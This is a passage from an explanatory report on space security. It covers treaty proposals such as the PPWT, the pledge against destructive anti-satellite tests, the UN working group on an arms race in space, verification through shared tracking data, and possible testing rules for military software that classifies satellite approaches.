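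The United States and China opened a defence telephone line in 2008 and reportedly agreed on a separate line for space in 2015. But either side can refuse a call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Contact between civil agencies may be easier. In 2025 China's space agency warned NASA that one of its satellites might collide with one of NASA's and offered to move its own, which a NASA official described as the first contact of its kind.

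### Limits on weapons

Russia and China proposed a treaty on the prevention of the placement of weapons in outer space, known as the PPWT, in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Parties would not put any weapon in outer space and would not use or threaten force against one another's space objects. The draft defines a weapon as a space object, or part of one, made or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt objects in space, in the air or on the ground, or to harm people.

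According to Raju, the United States calls the draft "fundamentally flawed" because it does not define space weapons comprehensively, leaves out many threats and has no robust means of checking compliance. Each complaint has some substance. The draft defines a weapon by the purpose it was built for, but a robotic arm that can tow away debris can also break an antenna. The draft would let a party keep building and testing ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, as long as it did not fire them at another party's satellite. It leaves verification to a possible later protocol.

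Supporters can reply that the ban on using force also covers weapons on the ground, and that the Outer Space Treaty has banned nuclear weapons in orbit since 1967 without any system for inspecting satellites. The second argument has been harder to make since 2024, when the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied it and vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban, and there are no inspectors to determine who is right.

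The two camps may be closer on verification than they were. In June 2026, six foreign ministers, including Russia's, called for binding agreements "subject to effective verification mechanisms", according to Xinhua's *CSTO foreign ministers call for preventing arms race in outer space* (2026). Their statement does not include a method for detecting a jammer inside a satellite.

Russia also promotes a simpler pledge, not to be the first to place weapons in space. The Russian broadcaster RT reported in July 2026 that Moscow would keep seeking support for it. But after the US Air Force secretary announced American weapons in orbit in September 2026, a state bound only by this pledge could argue that it no longer applied. In October, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, Russia proposed that states accept domestic and international legal commitments not to place weapons of any kind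 in space. US Space Command says that Russia already has operational anti-satellite weapons in space.

A ban on orbital weapons is becoming less likely. The United States plans to put missile interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, its new missile-defence system. In early December 2026 the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, Adm. Samuel Paparo, said that China had tested a space-based weapon for missile defence and tried to conceal it. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) adds that the US Air Force secretary has confirmed American weapons testing in space.

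A ban would reduce misreadings only if analysts believed that countries were obeying it. An analyst who trusted the ban would start with a lower estimate of the chance that an approaching satellite was armed, so the same alarm would cause less concern. An analyst who suspected cheating would judge satellites as before, or would be more suspicious of any with an undeclared payload.

The pledge on destructive anti-satellite tests has made more progress. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, and more than thirty other states had made the same promise by the end of 2023. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with China and Russia voting against and India abstaining. No state has conducted such a test since Russia did in November 2021.

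Canada wants to explore turning the pledge into a treaty. At VCDNP's July 2026 event in Geneva, Curtis Schmeichel of the Canadian foreign ministry compared it with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Negotiators settled for that partial ban because they could not agree on how to verify a complete one. A destructive missile test is also easy to observe, since the debris from a test like Russia's can be detected without machine learning.

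Critics say that the United States gives up little under the pledge, because it has already shown that it can hit a satellite, while a country that has never tested would give up the chance to learn. The pledge still allows missiles that deliberately miss, weapons that attack from orbit, and the possession of any of these. Those gaps matter for arms control. The pledge does less for warning, because it covers the kind of attack that is already easiest to recognise. It may still prevent some misreadings indirectly, since less debris means fewer satellites fail for no visible reason.

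### The UN working group

Diplomats now discuss most of these ideas in one UN forum, a working group on preventing an arms race in space that is open to all member states. The General Assembly set it up on 2 December 2024, merging an effort on norms of responsible behaviour with one on binding treaties. The group meets for two one-week sessions a year from 2025 to 2028. The earlier group on norms ended in September 2023 without even a procedural report, according to Project Ploughshares (2025), a Canadian peace research institute.

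The new group also started badly. At its first substantive session, in April 2025, Russia refused to treat the meeting as substantive until members had settled the agenda, the programme of work and the rules for observers. Some delegations would not adopt an agenda without a programme of work, but the group could not write a programme without an agenda. *Open in Name Only* (West, 2025) reports that Russia compared the agenda to a bride who was not the one expected, so the wedding could not go ahead. Germany replied that the group should not waste time on anecdotes. The main dispute was whether the agenda should include voluntary norms, and the week ended with no agenda adopted.

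In July 2025 the group's members agreed on two tracks, one for possible legal obligations and one for voluntary measures. Many topics appear in both, including the destruction of satellites and the protection of civilian services. Samson and West think this duplication keeps both camps in the talks but makes the talks less ambitious. More than 50 states spoke, but no delegation mentioned Golden Dome by name, and the United States spoke only once, to reply to another delegation. The group lets outside organisations make a single statement on the last day, after members have had a chance to object to their presence.

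By the session of 6 to 10 July 2026, the group had proposed wording to consider. Pakistan submitted its first text for the group's recommendations, and Canada presented its paper on a test ban. VCDNP offered draft language on close approaches and self-restraint, which its researcher Louis Reitmann based on a review of proposals that states have made since 2012. Sarah Erickson of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested exercises in which diplomats would work out how existing law applies to past incidents in space. These exercises could also show diplomats how little a duty officer knows in the first hour of an incident.

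The fourth session met in Geneva in late November 2026, after the American announcement about weapons in orbit. The Indian news site CGKhabar (2026) reported that on 24 November Iran read out a joint statement with China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba condemning the announcement as a danger to international peace. There appears to be no public report of the session agreeing on a text.

The group's recommendations are due in mid-2028, and they will not bind anyone unless states turn them into law or adopt them as policy. In late 2025 the United States and Israel were the only states to vote against the annual UN resolution on preventing an arms race in space, which passes by a large majority. Washington objected to the resolution's mention of the PPWT, which it regards as "a failure". Given the American position and Russia's insistence on binding law, the group is more likely to agree on a few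 notices and courtesies than on a treaty.

### What shared tracking data could verify

Outsiders can check some of these commitments with tracking data alone, but not all of them.

| Commitment | Sign of a breach | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of manoeuvres | A burn with no matching notice | Yes in LEO, for burns of about 1 cm/s or more along the orbit |
| No lingering within 50 km | Two satellites that stay close | Yes, but poorly just after a burn |
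| Consent to an approach | The target's operator objects | Only by asking the operator |
| No destructive missile tests | A launch followed by debris | Yes |
| No jamming of warning satellites | Interference from a known place | The place, but often not the purpose |
| No weapons in orbit | A weapon inside a satellite | No, unless somebody uses it |

Public data are usually good enough to check the first two rows. A day-old TLE in LEO has an error of about 1 km, so a 50 km limit is easy to check, while a 1 km limit would need better sensors. Public data can also establish which of two satellites made the approach, as in the case of Cosmos 2612. Software could use these data to compare every detected burn with the list of notices, without anyone having to guess at intent.

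A learned detector is better suited to this job than to threat warning because its errors do less harm. If it reports an unannounced manoeuvre that never happened, one government asks another an unnecessary question. The number of questions still matters. Without notices, a detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about eleven questions a day about Starlink's avoidance manoeuvres. If notices explained 95 per cent of those manoeuvres, it would raise about one every two days, which diplomats or a technical office could handle.

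States would probably not trust each other's models to decide whether an approach is hostile. A detector trained on Western labels has learned to classify close approaches by Russian satellites as hostile, and a Chinese model might have learned to do the same with American ones. Nobody outside the state that developed a model could be sure that the training data was complete or that the model had not been trained to overlook that state's own satellites. Publishing the model would reduce both doubts, but it would also show adversaries how to evade it.

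The organisation that monitors nuclear tests avoids this problem by leaving its members to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion, as the 1996 test-ban treaty specifies. Its stations around the world record seismic waves, sound and radioactive particles, and its data centre in Vienna sends every member the measurements and a list of detected events. The monitoring works even though the treaty has never entered into force.

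In a space version, states would share the raw directions and distances that their telescopes and radars measure, and each state would compute the orbits with its own software. Data would be hard to fake, because an invented sighting would have to fit a physically possible orbit and agree with observations from telescopes in other countries. States could more easily leave data out, as the United States already does in its public catalogue, but commercial trackers with sensors on several continents could fill part of that gap.

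Rivals have successfully shared warning data once, for a short time. Over the New Year of 2000, Russian and American officers watched American missile-warning data together in Colorado, in case computers that could not handle the new date produced false alarms. In June 2000 the two countries agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but disputes over issues such as taxes and liability delayed it, and it never opened.

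### Rules for the software

Most proposals on military AI concern the decision to use force. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined them. The promise is easy to make, since no state is known to want software to launch nuclear weapons, but it helps rule out one possible cause of disaster. It does not cover anything that happens before the decision, including the warnings a president would rely on.

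An American declaration on military AI came closer to covering those warnings. Its first version, in February 2023, called for human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear weapons. The version that other states endorsed that November left the passage out. More than 50 states have joined, but China and Russia have not. The declaration calls for rigorous testing of military AI but sets no minimum standard for passing.

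Talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons might produce binding limits on satellites that fire or jam by themselves. The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 under pressure to start negotiating a treaty. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that both countries were expected to resist. The meeting opened with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

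Such a treaty would not cover most of the danger described here, because a classifier that labels an approach hostile is not a weapon, and a commander who accepts its label in ten minutes has formally made a human decision. A rule could require the commander to check the label against something the software did not use, such as the target operator's account or data from a second kind of sensor, at least in GEO, where there is usually time. To protect a satellite from missile attacks in LEO, a state could let it move by itself but forbid it to attack anything. CSET wants this kind of limit in place before satellites carry AI pilots.

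Testing standards would have to deal with the shortage of real cases. By the rule of three, a developer needs about thirty real approaches, all detected, to rule out a miss rate above 10 per cent. Rival states could supply these by flying scripted approaches to their own satellites and identifying them to each other afterwards. In GEO, each flight would use a few metres per second of delta-v. The tests would measure whether software recognises an approach, but not whether it can recognise an intention to attack. Each side would also learn something about what the other's detectors miss, so the armed forces might agree to keep detection rates secret and publish false-alarm rates, which are also more useful for preventing a misreading.

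No international body is working on such a standard. In a 2025 report for UNIDIR, Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found that the UN had barely discussed AI in space security. This may be partly because diplomats who work on autonomous weapons and those who work on space meet in separate forums. The space working group's topics for 2026 were the destruction of satellites, the protection of civilian services, weapons in orbit and close approaches. A member state could raise software that judges close approaches under the last topic without a new mandate.
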